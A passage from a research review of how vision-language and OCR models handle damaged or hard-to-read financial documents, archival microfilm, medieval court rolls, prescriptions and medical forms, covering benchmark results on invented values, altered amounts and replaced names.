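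The training did little harm to ordinary reading. On three groups of undamaged OCRBench questions, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 before training. The paper gives fair evidence that a small model can learn to mark artificial damage without losing its ability to read undamaged text. It gives much less evidence about creases, wear and glare on real cards, and the commercial models in it are now several generations old.

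### Newer models on blurred documents

The best source on more recent models is OCR-Robust, which Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* to test 18 systems on 812 questions. Documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material account for 482 questions, and charts, tables and geometry diagrams for the other 330. Many of the questions require some reasoning as well as reading. The researchers damaged every image in five ways (two kinds of blur, a wavy distortion, shifted colours and artificial snow), each at three strengths.

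In the table, "kept" is the accuracy under the worst of the 15 conditions as a percentage of the accuracy on clean images.

| System | Documents, clean | Documents, kept | Charts and tables, clean | Charts and tables, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 92.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 79.9% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7% | 87.5% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 88.2% | 49.7% | 76.2% |
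| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9% | 75.3% | 26.4% | 80.5% |

In the worst condition, the systems kept on average 82.6% of their clean accuracy on documents, but only 67.6% on charts, tables and diagrams. The larger drop matters for financial pages, which are full of tables. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the best clean score on charts, tables and diagrams, but lost more than a third of it in the worst condition. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when given only extracted text than when shown the clean image, especially for tables.

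Real documents often have several kinds of damage at once, and the effects don't simply add up. In a small trial with GPT-5.1 on the document questions, snow and coarse pixels together lowered the score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Several other pairs lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

OCR-Robust gives no credit for abstention. The prompt tells the model to output only the answer, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference or means the same. A model that replies "unreadable" therefore gets the same mark as one that invents a wrong number, while a correct guess gets full credit. The benchmark measures how well models read damaged text, and the researchers deliberately avoided damage that destroys it. Coarse pixelation had the strongest effect of the 18 kinds of damage they first tried, but they left it out of the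 main test because it made characters unrecognisable at moderate strength.

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the questions without the images to check for guessing. It answered about 17% correctly. Many of the questions it got right contained everything needed for the answer, as in some mathematics problems. In another case, the abbreviation "RM" was enough to suggest Malaysia.

### A missing digit on an invoice

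Financial documents often state the same information twice. The lines of an invoice add up to its total, and a cheque gives its amount in both figures and words. Clerks rely on this repetition to catch mistakes and fraud. A model can also use it to fill gaps, which can defeat the clerks' checks.

Take an invented invoice with two lines, 120.00 and 3?.50, where a stain covers one digit. The printed total is 158.50. If the lines add up to the total, the second line must be:

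158.50 − 120.00 = 38.50

This is a good inference, because the line could be anything from 30.50 to 39.50 in steps of one, and only 38.50 fits the total. But it depends on the supplier having added correctly and the total including no discount or delivery charge.

If the amount under the stain is actually 33.50, the correct total is 153.50 and the supplier has overcharged by 5.00. If the software enters 38.50 as a reading, the lines will match the total, hiding the overcharge. A later check of the sum will pass because the software worked out the missing amount from the total. It would be safer to record "3?.50" as the reading and store 38.50 separately, labelled as inferred from the total. An accountant could still use the inferred figure, and would know to look at the paper before paying.

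*From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 documents from ReceiptBench, a collection of 10,656 real receipts, tickets and invoices. Some models changed the price of a line, or added a tax line that wasn't on the page, so that the items matched the total. Where the total was missing, models sometimes added up the lines and entered the result as the total. The researchers noticed these problems particularly with Gemini 3 Pro, but the paper doesn't give a separate count of them, so their frequency is unknown.

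ReceiptBench does count invented values in general. It attributes 516 errors by Gemini 3 Pro to hallucination, compared with 248 by a Qwen3-VL-4B model that the team trained on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro often made up an invoice number when a receipt had none, although the prompt asked for an empty string. The Qwen model erred more often by omission, leaving out 849 values that were on the page. The collectors had checked each document for legibility, so these errors mostly concern information that was absent or hard to find, rather than destroyed.

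Wang and colleagues also used GRPO, but with a different reward. For each field, the model earns:

| | Model gives a value | Model leaves the field empty |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt has a value | 0 to 1, depending on how well it matches | 0 |
| The receipt has no value | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The reward for a correct blank is small so that the model doesn't learn to leave everything empty. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this stage cut false positives for invoice numbers from 398 to 142 and for invoice dates from 410 to 128.

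The same reward does not discourage guesses at damaged text. If one digit of a receipt's invoice number is illegible, an empty field and a wrong guess both score 0, while a correct guess scores 1, so guessing can only raise the score. The reward in KIE-HVQA is better suited to this case because it treats unrecognisable characters as a separate class.

It is also unclear whether the training solved the problem of altered prices. False positives among the line items fell by 20%, but the overall score for line items also fell, from 0.646 to 0.637, and from 0.648 to 0.622 with the 4B model. A smaller model, InternVL3-2B, got much worse at the whole task during the GRPO stage.

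### Cheques with the figures blacked out

Cheques allow a cleaner experiment because they give the amount in both figures and words, so a researcher can cover one and leave the other. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) reports such an experiment at the bank BNY with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the figures and words disagree, banks go by the words, and the disagreement may be a sign of fraud. Software that reported matching amounts for such a cheque would hide the disagreement.

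From a public collection, the researchers chose 243 cheques whose two recorded amounts differed, counting a blank entry as zero. They measured how often a model gave the same amount for both.

| What the model could see | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The whole cheque | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Figures blacked out, words visible | 73.7% | 49.0% |
| Words blacked out, figures visible | 6.2% | 5.8% |

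In the two conditions with a black box, the model had to give the covered amount from the blacked-out image and the other amount from the full one. The blank entries complicate the result because the cheque itself may not have been blank where the data is. But 124 of the cheques had two different recorded amounts, so matching answers for those cheques can't both be right. With the figures covered, the rates for these cheques were 71.0% and 52.4%.

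The words seem the likeliest source of the covered amount, since they were in plain view and so many answers matched them. Choi and colleagues are more cautious, because agreement alone doesn't prove that one amount was copied from the other. The third row of the table supports their caution. A general habit of making the two amounts agree should work in both directions, but covering the words had almost no effect.

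A solid black box is an unusual kind of damage, so the rates for cheques without added damage are closer to what to expect in normal use. Among the 124 cheques with two different amounts, GPT-4.1 gave matching amounts for 9.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 4.0%. On 598 Indian cheques from two other collections, the rates were between 4.0% and 6.0%.

Asking the models how sure they were gave little protection against these errors. In a separate run, GPT-4.1's stated confidence averaged about 95 out of 100 when its two amounts wrongly matched. Across all cheques, it averaged 84 for the amount in figures and 75 for the amount in words. A bank that sent only low-confidence cheques to a clerk would therefore miss most of the wrongly matched amounts. Claude's confidence in the figures, however, fell from 76 to 65 when its amounts wrongly matched.

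Showing the model less of the cheque helped in one arrangement. When the researchers took the figures from a tight crop and the words from the whole cheque, agreement fell to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and 1.6% for Claude. The crop contained no words from which the model could infer the figures. Taking the words from a crop and the figures from the whole cheque raised agreement to about 15%. The figures stayed visible in both arrangements, so neither shows what a model would do with a crop of an unreadable amount.

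The researchers also tried adding a picture of ten worked examples to the prompt. This raised the share of cheques with both amounts right from 64.6% to 73.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 41.2% to 52.7% for Claude. Claude's rate of wrongly matching amounts fell from 7.0% to 0.4%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 2.9% to 9.5%, which a bank would have missed if it looked only at accuracy.

Using a cheque's amount in words to fill in its amount in figures is also risky because the words are often handwritten. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (2025) found an average character error rate of 7% for GPT-4 across eight cheque fields, and amounts in words were among the most error-prone. If the model misreads the words, the same wrong amount could appear in both fields, and the match would make it look correct.

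### Wrong dates and amounts on readable pages

Models also invent some values when the document is undamaged. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on 750 synthetic cheques and told the models to return an empty string for any unreadable field. Most commercial systems had F1 scores between 0.96 and 0.99 on amounts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87. Dates were much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 wrong dates and 304 correct ones, because it tended to report anything on the cheque that looked like a date.

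The researchers trained a small Qwen model on about 3,000 of their own cheques, and it scored 0.957 on dates in the main test. When they gave it 400 Indian cheques with a different layout, it returned 06/05/2024 for every one. All the training cheques were dated 2024, which explains the year but not why the day and month never changed. Allowing the model to leave a field empty made no difference. This result is a good reason for companies that train a model on their own forms to test it on forms from other sources.

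A transcription of a longer financial document can look almost perfect and still have the wrong amounts. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 systems correctly transcribed 9,481 important facts that annotators had marked on 859 real pages, mostly from contracts and company filings. A missing bracket counts as an error, because accountants write a loss of 1,200 as "(1,200)".

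| System | Word overlap with the page | Numbers correct | Currency symbols and units correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 59.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

MinerU2.5, an OCR system, got nearly all the digits right but lost almost half of the signs and words that show whether a figure is in dollars or in millions. GPT-5 did better on those signs and words but got wrong or left out a third of the numbers. The scoring counts omissions as errors, so these results don't show how many numbers either system invented.

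Financial experts also reviewed 306 transcribed pages from six of the systems. At least one important fact was wrong on 16% of the pages from the best system, Llama 4 Maverick, and on 75% of those from the worst, Gemma-3n-E4B. In the GPT-4o and Gemma transcriptions, the experts found sentences that began correctly but finished with the ending of an earlier sentence that started the same way.

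## Damaged microfilm from the Uruguayan dictatorship archive

The Berrutti archive in Uruguay has real damage, whereas researchers added most of the damage in the tests on cards and receipts. The archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly typed reports that government agencies produced under the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, often with handwritten notes. According to Real World Radio's *Relatives of people disappeared by the dictatorship in Uruguay launch software*, officials found 1,400 reels in 2006 at the army's intelligence school and the Defence Ministry. The archive is named after Azucena Berrutti, the defence minister at the time.

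### How investigators use the archive

Uruguay's presidency counts 197 people who disappeared in detention between 1968 and 1985, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay deepens its search for the dictatorship's disappeared* (2026). In June 2026, the education ministry, the national human rights institution and the University of the Republic (Udelar) agreed to organise the state's scattered archives for court investigations and victims. Mariana Mota, who heads the human rights institution, said many case files contain "very minimal information". Investigators therefore need the state archives to trace which places a person passed through and to confirm or rule out a disappearance.

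Nobody can read three million pages for each case, so investigators depend on searchable text. Volunteers transcribe difficult passages through a program called LUISA. According to Udelar, the project's transcriptions go into a database that historians and sociologists query. Nuestramemoria, a regional project, plans to add AI search and knowledge graphs, which store people, places and events as linked records.

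In an invented example, a typed list of prisoners at a barracks has eleven names and the transcript has twelve. A search for the twelfth person will return a page that seems to place them there, and a family or a judge may spend months on the lead. If the software instead replaces one prisoner's name with another, a search for the real prisoner will miss the page, and nobody will have a reason to open it. A garbled name can also make a search fail, but anyone who sees it will know to check the scan.

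### Low medians and high means

Gardella and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 pages that the human rights institution had approved for release. They chose only systems that run on local computers, because the archive is too sensitive to send to outside companies. Four of the 17 were traditional OCR systems, ten were vision-language models specialised in OCR, and three were general-purpose vision-language models. The table gives character error rates for some of the systems.

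| System | Class | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General-purpose | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | General-purpose | 2.01% | 9.19% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen's median error rate with reasoning was 1.72%, so 88 of the 175 pages had that rate or lower. The mean was 11.17%, so the other 87 pages must have averaged at least 20.7%. A small number of very bad pages could produce a mean this high. If 159 pages had an error rate of 2% and 16 had a rate of 100%, the mean would be about 11%.

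Tesseract's mean is also about 9 points above its median, so some pages are probably hard for every system. But Tesseract's typical page is visibly poor, with about one character in eight wrong. An archivist who checked a few of Qwen's pages would probably see nearly perfect text and might not expect the failures.

The ranking also depends on whether error rates are compared by median or mean. The medians broadly support the researchers' conclusion that vision-language models substantially outperform traditional OCR, but DocTR and PP-OCRv5 had lower mean error rates than Qwen with reasoning. Reasoning lowered Qwen's median error rate but raised its mean by two points.

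### Four kinds of failure

Error rates don't show what went wrong on a page, so Gardella and colleagues also read the transcripts. They found four recurring kinds of failure, which they illustrate with examples but do not count.

Some transcripts lacked the beginning, the end or a block in the middle of the page. In others, the model started correctly and then, often after a long row of dots on the page, repeated itself until it stopped. Karamolegkou and colleagues found such loops on 1.1% of one model's Greek pages and never in the output of the two traditional systems. Missing or repeated text raises the error rate sharply, so these failures probably explain much of the gap between Qwen's median and mean error rates.

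**Corrected spelling.** Qwen with reasoning corrected the typist's "avejas" but left "permamentes" (for *permanentes*, "permanent") unchanged. Inconsistent correction makes the transcripts harder to search, because a user can't predict which spelling they will contain. Surya-OCR made fewer corrections than the other vision-language models, but it often read ambiguous strokes as English words, although the documents are in Spanish. DocTR didn't seem to correct spelling, though it misread some words. The FaithC4 tests measured this kind of correction under controlled conditions.

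Models also wrote words that matched nothing on the page. In lists of people, they added names that weren't in the document, even where the typing was clear. This may be especially common in lists because almost any surname is a plausible next entry.

In other cases, the model replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, and left the rest of the sentence intact. Most of these errors occurred where the original words were clearly legible, so a system that sent only blurred passages to a human reviewer would miss them.

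Replacing one word with another barely affects the character error rate. Changing "Pérez" to "Suárez" takes three edits, which adds 0.15 percentage points on a page of 2,000 characters. Longer inventions are easier to detect because they raise the rate more. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to transcribe German patent records, a single invented entry would add 2–3% to the character error rate of a whole volume.

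### The instruction to mark unreadable text

The researchers gave every model that accepts free instructions the same prompt, which ended, "Do not invent missing text. Use [ilegible] only for unreadable text." They compared several models' transcripts of a region too degraded for any text to be recovered. Most of the models wrote plausible words there instead of [ilegible], and the words differed between models.

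The models' disagreement is good evidence that the words did not come from the image. If the remaining marks had favoured one reading, the models should have tended towards it. With no readable strokes, each model can rely only on its own prior. Comparing several models could therefore reveal some invented words, although models sometimes agree on wrong words, as they did in the test with misspelt signs.

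The researchers did not count how many unreadable passages each model marked or filled in, so the study doesn't show how often the instruction fails. They also didn't run the same models without the instruction, so they can't rule out that it prevented some inventions elsewhere. The word "only" in the instruction may also have discouraged models from using the mark in doubtful cases. Systems with a fixed prompt never received the instruction, so their inventions are not evidence that it failed.

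The instruction covers only unreadable text, so a model could follow it perfectly and still replace a legible name. The prompt also included instructions to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text, but no specific warning against changing names.

### How many real names survive

The same six researchers later measured how well the systems preserve important details (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026, *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*). They marked 5,209 mentions of people, places, organisations, dates and identifiers on the 175 pages, then checked how many appeared letter for letter in each transcript.

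| System | All mentions | People | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | 85.4% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | 68.0% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Surya-OCR | 67.2% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| DocTR | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.1% |
| Tesseract | 49.4% | 44.3% | 35.4% |

Surya-OCR had the lowest mean character error rate in the first study, but it got nearly half of the personal names wrong or left them out. Qwen with reasoning had the best median error rate but preserved far fewer names than Qwen without reasoning. Part of that loss may come from a few failed pages, because the number of name mentions per page ranges from 2 to 375, and a system that missed one long list would lose hundreds of names.

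Many of DocTR's errors were small. It often got accented vowels and the letter ñ wrong, which is partly why it rose from thirteenth place to fourth when the researchers allowed up to two wrong characters. A search that tolerates small spelling differences could still find names with such errors, but not a name that a model had replaced with a quite different one.

Mariño and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't penalise invented names. A transcript that listed all eleven prisoners and an invented twelfth would score 100%. The two studies therefore show that these systems invent names and lose many real ones, but not how often they invent names.

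Speed may also determine which system an archive uses. Qwen took 53.9 seconds per page and DocTR took 0.57. At those speeds, one machine would take about five years to transcribe three million pages with Qwen and about 20 days with DocTR.

### Counts from English court rolls

*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does count transcripts with invented text. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro images of 20 medieval criminal and civil court cases, written in heavily abbreviated Latin in a script that only a few dozen scholars can read. For nine cases, the output had the wrong number of lines, and the researchers found text in it that was not in the manuscript. Gemini returned nothing for two cases, and its word error rate was below 30% for only three.

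Unlike the Uruguayan prompt, this one told Gemini to give its best guess when unsure and not to write "[?]". The result therefore doesn't show whether the model can mark gaps, though inventing whole lines goes well beyond guessing at a doubtful word. The count may also be too low, because the researchers looked for invented text only in transcripts with the wrong number of lines. Two other transcripts had the right number of lines but word error rates of 88% and 94%.

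Other models did worse or declined the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to transcribe the cases. GPT-5.1 refused the longer cases and, when asked for just the first few lines, produced text unrelated to the manuscript. The refusals are more useful to a historian than the invented text.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own recognisers on about 3,600 lines. One was a traditional CTC design with a small statistical language model, and another, TrOCR, generates its output token by token. TrOCR got slightly more words right (a word error rate of 16.3% against 17.8%) but fewer characters (a character error rate of 6.9% against 6.0%). It often produced a grammatical Latin word unrelated to the case, which makes the correct reading harder to work out than a misspelling would.

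The team's specialists in medieval handwriting consider a wrong word that fits the sentence the most dangerous kind of error, because nothing prompts the reader to check it. In a four-line sample, the traditional recogniser made ten errors, including one of this kind. After Gemini corrected the text without seeing the image, the text had four errors, including three of this kind. In one of them, Gemini had changed a clearly written "ea" to "eam". Four lines are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show how correction can reduce the number of errors and still make a text more misleading.

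Giving a language model the image does not remove the problem. Isom (2025), in *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis*, gave a model both the image and a recogniser's draft for fifteenth-century English court cases. Word error rates in the four test cases ranged from 2.0% to 6.3%, but some of the errors changed the facts. A dispute over one bullock became a dispute over goods, and Ewan Barlawe's first name became Bartholomew. In the case with the lowest error rate, the recogniser had garbled the defendant's surname, Hyotte, as "exyote", and the language model changed it to "ex post", a Latin phrase meaning "afterwards".

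Isom had the model list alternative readings for doubtful names, a form of flagged guess. This helped in some cases, but in one the correct name, Calney, was not on the list. The scoring also did not penalize a wrong name if the right one was among the alternatives, so the 2.0% figure makes the text look more accurate than it is. In a fourth case, about an abduction, the transcript and the published edition disagreed on the place, the hour and the name of a guarantor. But that edition abridges the court record, so some of these differences may not be the model's errors.

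*Seeing Justice Clearly* (2025) tested vision-language models on translating modern handwritten legal documents from Marathi, an Indian language. The models sometimes described a document in general terms instead of translating its wording, and human reviewers judged them too imprecise for legal use.

### Evidence on closed models

Gardella and colleagues' results don't cover the strongest commercial models, which run only on their companies' servers. Evidence from other historical documents is mixed. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, a newsletter article, reports no hallucinations when Gemini 3 Pro transcribed historical handwriting. Most of the model's errors were corrections to the original spelling, capitals and punctuation. A follow-up, Generative History's *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, reports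 four or five errors per page, not counting capitals and punctuation, and warns that these could be fatal if they affect names or numbers.

Layout can matter as much as legibility. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* describes a test of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on readable Chinese newspaper clippings from the 1940s, whose vertical text runs from right to left. When the models could no longer follow an article, they made up plausible passages.

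*METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) counted hallucinations directly, but on only five handwritten documents. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced none, GPT-5.1 produced one, and two versions of the small open model DeepSeek-OCR produced two each. Five documents are too few to show that a model is safe, because a model that invented text on 45% of such documents would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing five transcripts with no invented text.

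Newer models do well on easier material. In a benchmark run by RISE, a humanities research group at the University of Basel, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98.4 on printed German advertisements from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Those pages are hard to read because of their old typeface, but parts of the Uruguayan microfilm have no readable text left.

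## Handwritten prescriptions and maternity records

Most of the archive studies had models produce running text. Hospitals and pharmacies more often want a structured record with fixed fields for each drug, dose and test result, which gives a model fewer ways to mark a word as illegible. Staff also tend to fill in medical forms in a hurry, using private abbreviations and writing notes outside the boxes.

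### Legibility labels in RxScribe Bench

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 real prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India. Each model read every prescription three times, for a total of 600 readings per model. For each reading, the model received the image and a schema listing the fields to fill in and the type of value each one takes. It had no separate OCR text and no second attempt.

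The schema includes a table with one row per medicine. The columns are the drug's name as written, a corrected name where needed, the active ingredient, the frequency, the duration, the dosage form and whether to take it with meals. Strength has no column of its own, so the results don't show how often a model misread 500 mg as 50 mg. Other fields cover the patient's condition and administrative details such as the prescriber's name.

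Two annotators independently recorded the value and legibility of every field, and a reviewer settled their disagreements. The legibility label determines how the test treats a blank:

| Label | What the annotators found | Model leaves a blank | Model gives a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A readable value | Miss | Compared with the reference |
| Partial or Blur | A value that is hard to read but recoverable | Miss | Compared with the reference |
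| Not Visible | No value | Correct | Fabrication |

Somil and colleagues call the Partial and Blur fields "hard". A model that leaves one of these fields blank has missed a value that a person managed to read, although researchers disagree about whether a blank should count against a model as much as a wrong answer.

None of these labels clearly covers writing that nobody could read. Partial and Blur apply only to recoverable fields, and the paper describes the Not Visible fields as having no content to report. The benchmark therefore tests difficult fields and empty ones, but not illegible ones, such as a number with a digit destroyed by a smudge.

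The paper counts 1,740 hard fields and 19,665 clear ones. These and the paper's other totals for the reference are all multiples of three, which suggests that it counts each field once per run. If so, there are 580 distinct hard fields, or about three per prescription. The annotators agreed exactly on 96% of all values. But hard fields make up only 8% of the fields with a value, so if all the disagreements were in hard fields, they could affect about half of those fields.

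### What the four axes measure

The researchers report four measures, which they call axes, and don't combine them into a single score:

- Correctness combines precision and recall. Precision is the credit a model earns divided by the number of fields it filled in, and recall is the same credit divided by the number of fields that have a value.
- Hallucination counts unsupported values in three tiers: medications, other clinical information and administrative details.
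- Engagement is the share of hard and clear fields that a model attempted, and the share of Not Visible fields that it left blank.
- Robustness compares the credit a model earned on hard fields with the credit it earned on clear ones.

In an invented example, a prescription has ten values. A model gets seven right, misreads one, leaves two blank and fills in one field that should be empty. Its precision is 7/9, or 78%, and its recall is 7/10, or 70%. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of the two, 74%.

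GPT-5.6 had the highest correctness score, 68.1%, and Claude Opus 5 the lowest, 61.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, scored in between. All four did much worse on the medicine table (47% to 58%) than on the other fields (76% to 79%). Part of that gap comes from the marking, because a nearly correct answer gets no credit in the medicine table but partial credit elsewhere.

### Invented drugs and wrong ingredients

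The table gives the number of fabrications over each model's 600 readings.

| Model | Medications | Other clinical information | Administrative details | Average per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 3.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 3.69 |

GPT-5.6 averaged one medication fabrication per reading. The medication tier includes both adding a drug that isn't on the prescription and naming the wrong active ingredient for a drug that is. According to Somil and colleagues, wrong ingredients were more common. If that holds for GPT-5.6 alone, it added fewer than 300 drugs over its 600 readings. The paper doesn't give the exact split.

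Doctors usually write only a brand name, so the schema requires an ingredient that isn't on the page. The model has to supply it from general knowledge, and the test counts it as a fabrication only if it is wrong. A pharmacist could dispense the right brand despite such an error, but software that checks for drug interactions might use the wrong ingredient.

The count of added drugs may also include some bad misreadings. The scoring program pairs each drug in the output with the most similar one in the reference, but the paper doesn't give the program's thresholds for a match. A badly garbled name might therefore count as one missing drug and one added drug.

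### Attempts at hard fields

| Model | Hard fields attempted | Clear fields attempted | Not Visible fields left blank | Credit on the hard fields it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78% | 89% | 93% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 88% | 83% | 63% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 76% | 86% | 91% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 89% | 79% | 58% |

The models left 19% to 24% of the hard fields blank, and 11% to 14% of the clear ones. At least half of the blanks on hard fields may therefore have nothing to do with handwriting. A user who treats a blank field as a sign of illegible writing will often be wrong.

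Somil and colleagues conclude that models more willing to attempt hard fields are also more likely to fill in empty ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 fit this pattern, since they attempted the most hard fields and filled in the most empty ones. GPT-5.6 fits less well, because it attempted more hard fields than Muse Spark 1.2 and also left more of the empty fields blank.

When the models did answer a hard field, they earned 58% to 63% of the possible credit, versus 73% to 79% on clear fields. The medicine table has no column for doubt. If skipped fields count as zero, the scores on hard fields fall to between 46% and 51%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. Muse Spark 1.2's score dropped the least from clear to hard fields, but mainly because its score on clear fields was the lowest.

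### A misread dose that changed the drug

Context can help with a difficult prescription, because a drug's name narrows the likely doses and a dose narrows the likely drugs. But context can also spread an error from one field to another. Jacobs, dos Anjos Botas Beca and colleagues (2026) describe a case from a Dutch hospital in *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*. A model misread a 500 mg dose of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in 30 mg tablets, and the transcript named gliclazide, a diabetes drug, instead.

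The researchers think the model changed the drug to fit the dose. They didn't test this, for example by covering the dose to see whether the model then gave the right name. If they are right, the error resembles the one in the invoice, where the model derived the missing amount from the total. The two wrong values would agree with each other, so a check for impossible doses would miss the error.

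The models rarely replaced one drug with another. In the study, 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians each copied out a list of ten medicines in their usual handwriting, and three GPT models transcribed the photographs. The best, GPT-4.1, had a median score of 38.5 out of 40. It replaced ciprofloxacin with another drug on two of 17 lists. Scores were higher for handwriting that ten raters judged more legible.

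Unusual instructions caused more trouble than drug names. GPT-4.1 misread the dose or frequency in 3% of ordinary entries, compared with 14% of entries with no strength given, 27% of those with specific times and 35% of those marked "as needed". The model's knowledge of which wordings are likely may help less with unusual instructions, but some of them are also longer and contain more text to misread. These models are several generations old, and the participants probably wrote more neatly than busy ward staff would.

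### Maternity forms from South Africa

Pather and colleagues tested models on a form that is harder to read, the two-page spread that South African clinics use to record a pregnancy. It contains tick boxes, dates, measurements and notes, and several members of staff may write on it. The researchers tested 17 models on four synthetic forms, then nine of those models on 49 real ones. The table shows results for six of the nine on the real forms.

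| Model | Accuracy, all fields | Accuracy, filled-in fields only | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 78% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84% | 73% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 51% | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57% | 31% | 17% |

The 85% includes fields that the model correctly left empty. On fields with a fixed set of answers, such as the type of delivery, the best models had F1 scores of about 0.9, with common answers weighted more heavily. Free text was much harder. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had a word error rate of 50%, and no model got the "other" field for test results exactly right on any form.

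In every row of the paper's results, the hallucination rate equals 100% minus the accuracy on empty fields, so it measures only the share of empty fields that the model filled in. It doesn't count wrong values in fields that had writing. The form has 194 fields, and the accuracy figures imply that about half were empty, so a rate of 6% means roughly six unsupported entries per form. GPT-5.4 would also have given a wrong value or no value for about 23 of the fields that had writing, and some of those wrong values may be invented too.

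The hallucination rate may also include some answers that followed the prompt. The models filled in 96% to 100% of the empty fields for four items: the method of estimating the due date, a family history of diabetes, a family history of tuberculosis, and HIV status at the first visit. For the first three, the prompt told the models to write "0" if a box was empty. The paper doesn't show how the reference recorded an empty box, but if it left the field empty, a model that followed the prompt would be marked wrong. For the due-date boxes, Pather and colleagues instead suggest that the models mistook the layout for a tick.

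These scores don't show which fields a model had trouble reading, because the models skipped such fields or filled them in without marking them as uncertain. A question mark could be ambiguous on these forms, since staff already use "?" to mean "unknown" and the prompt instructed the models to copy it. A pipeline would need a different mark for the model's uncertain readings.

### Required fields and lists of permitted values

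A schema can limit a model's answers in two ways. The developer can describe the schema in the prompt, which the model may disobey, or the software can block every token that would make the output invalid. Suppose that a model reading a smudged test result gives these probabilities (invented figures): 90% for null, the usual code for no value, 8% for "Negative" and 2% for "Positive". If the schema permits only the last two, the software removes null and rescales the rest:

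P("Negative") = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 80%

The stored result will probably be "Negative", although the model gave that answer only an 8% chance, and the record does not show the 90%.

Developers can avoid this by adding null to the list. According to OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs*, the company's feature for enforcing schemas requires every field to be present but lets developers allow null as a value. The guide also warns that a model may hallucinate to fit the schema if the input is unrelated to it.

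Some instructions make the problem worse. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract structured data from images, has a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't extract. If the field has a list of permitted values and no default, the model must enter the first value on the list. In the South African template, the list for the HIV test result is "Positive", "Negative", so an unreadable result would become "Positive" under this rule. The rule for free text is safer because the model normally enters "#" signs, which a reader can recognise as a placeholder.

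In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured the effect of the format by keeping the input and the question the same. The input was the text of a social media post with its like and reply counts, but not the replies themselves. The models had to describe how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the counts, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

| Model | Free prose | Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" or null | Required fields with no such option |
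|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open models | 65% to 100% | 92% to 100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when answering in prose but always did when the form required one. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing under the strictest format because it refused to fill in the form and wrote an explanation instead, which ordinary software would treat as a failure.

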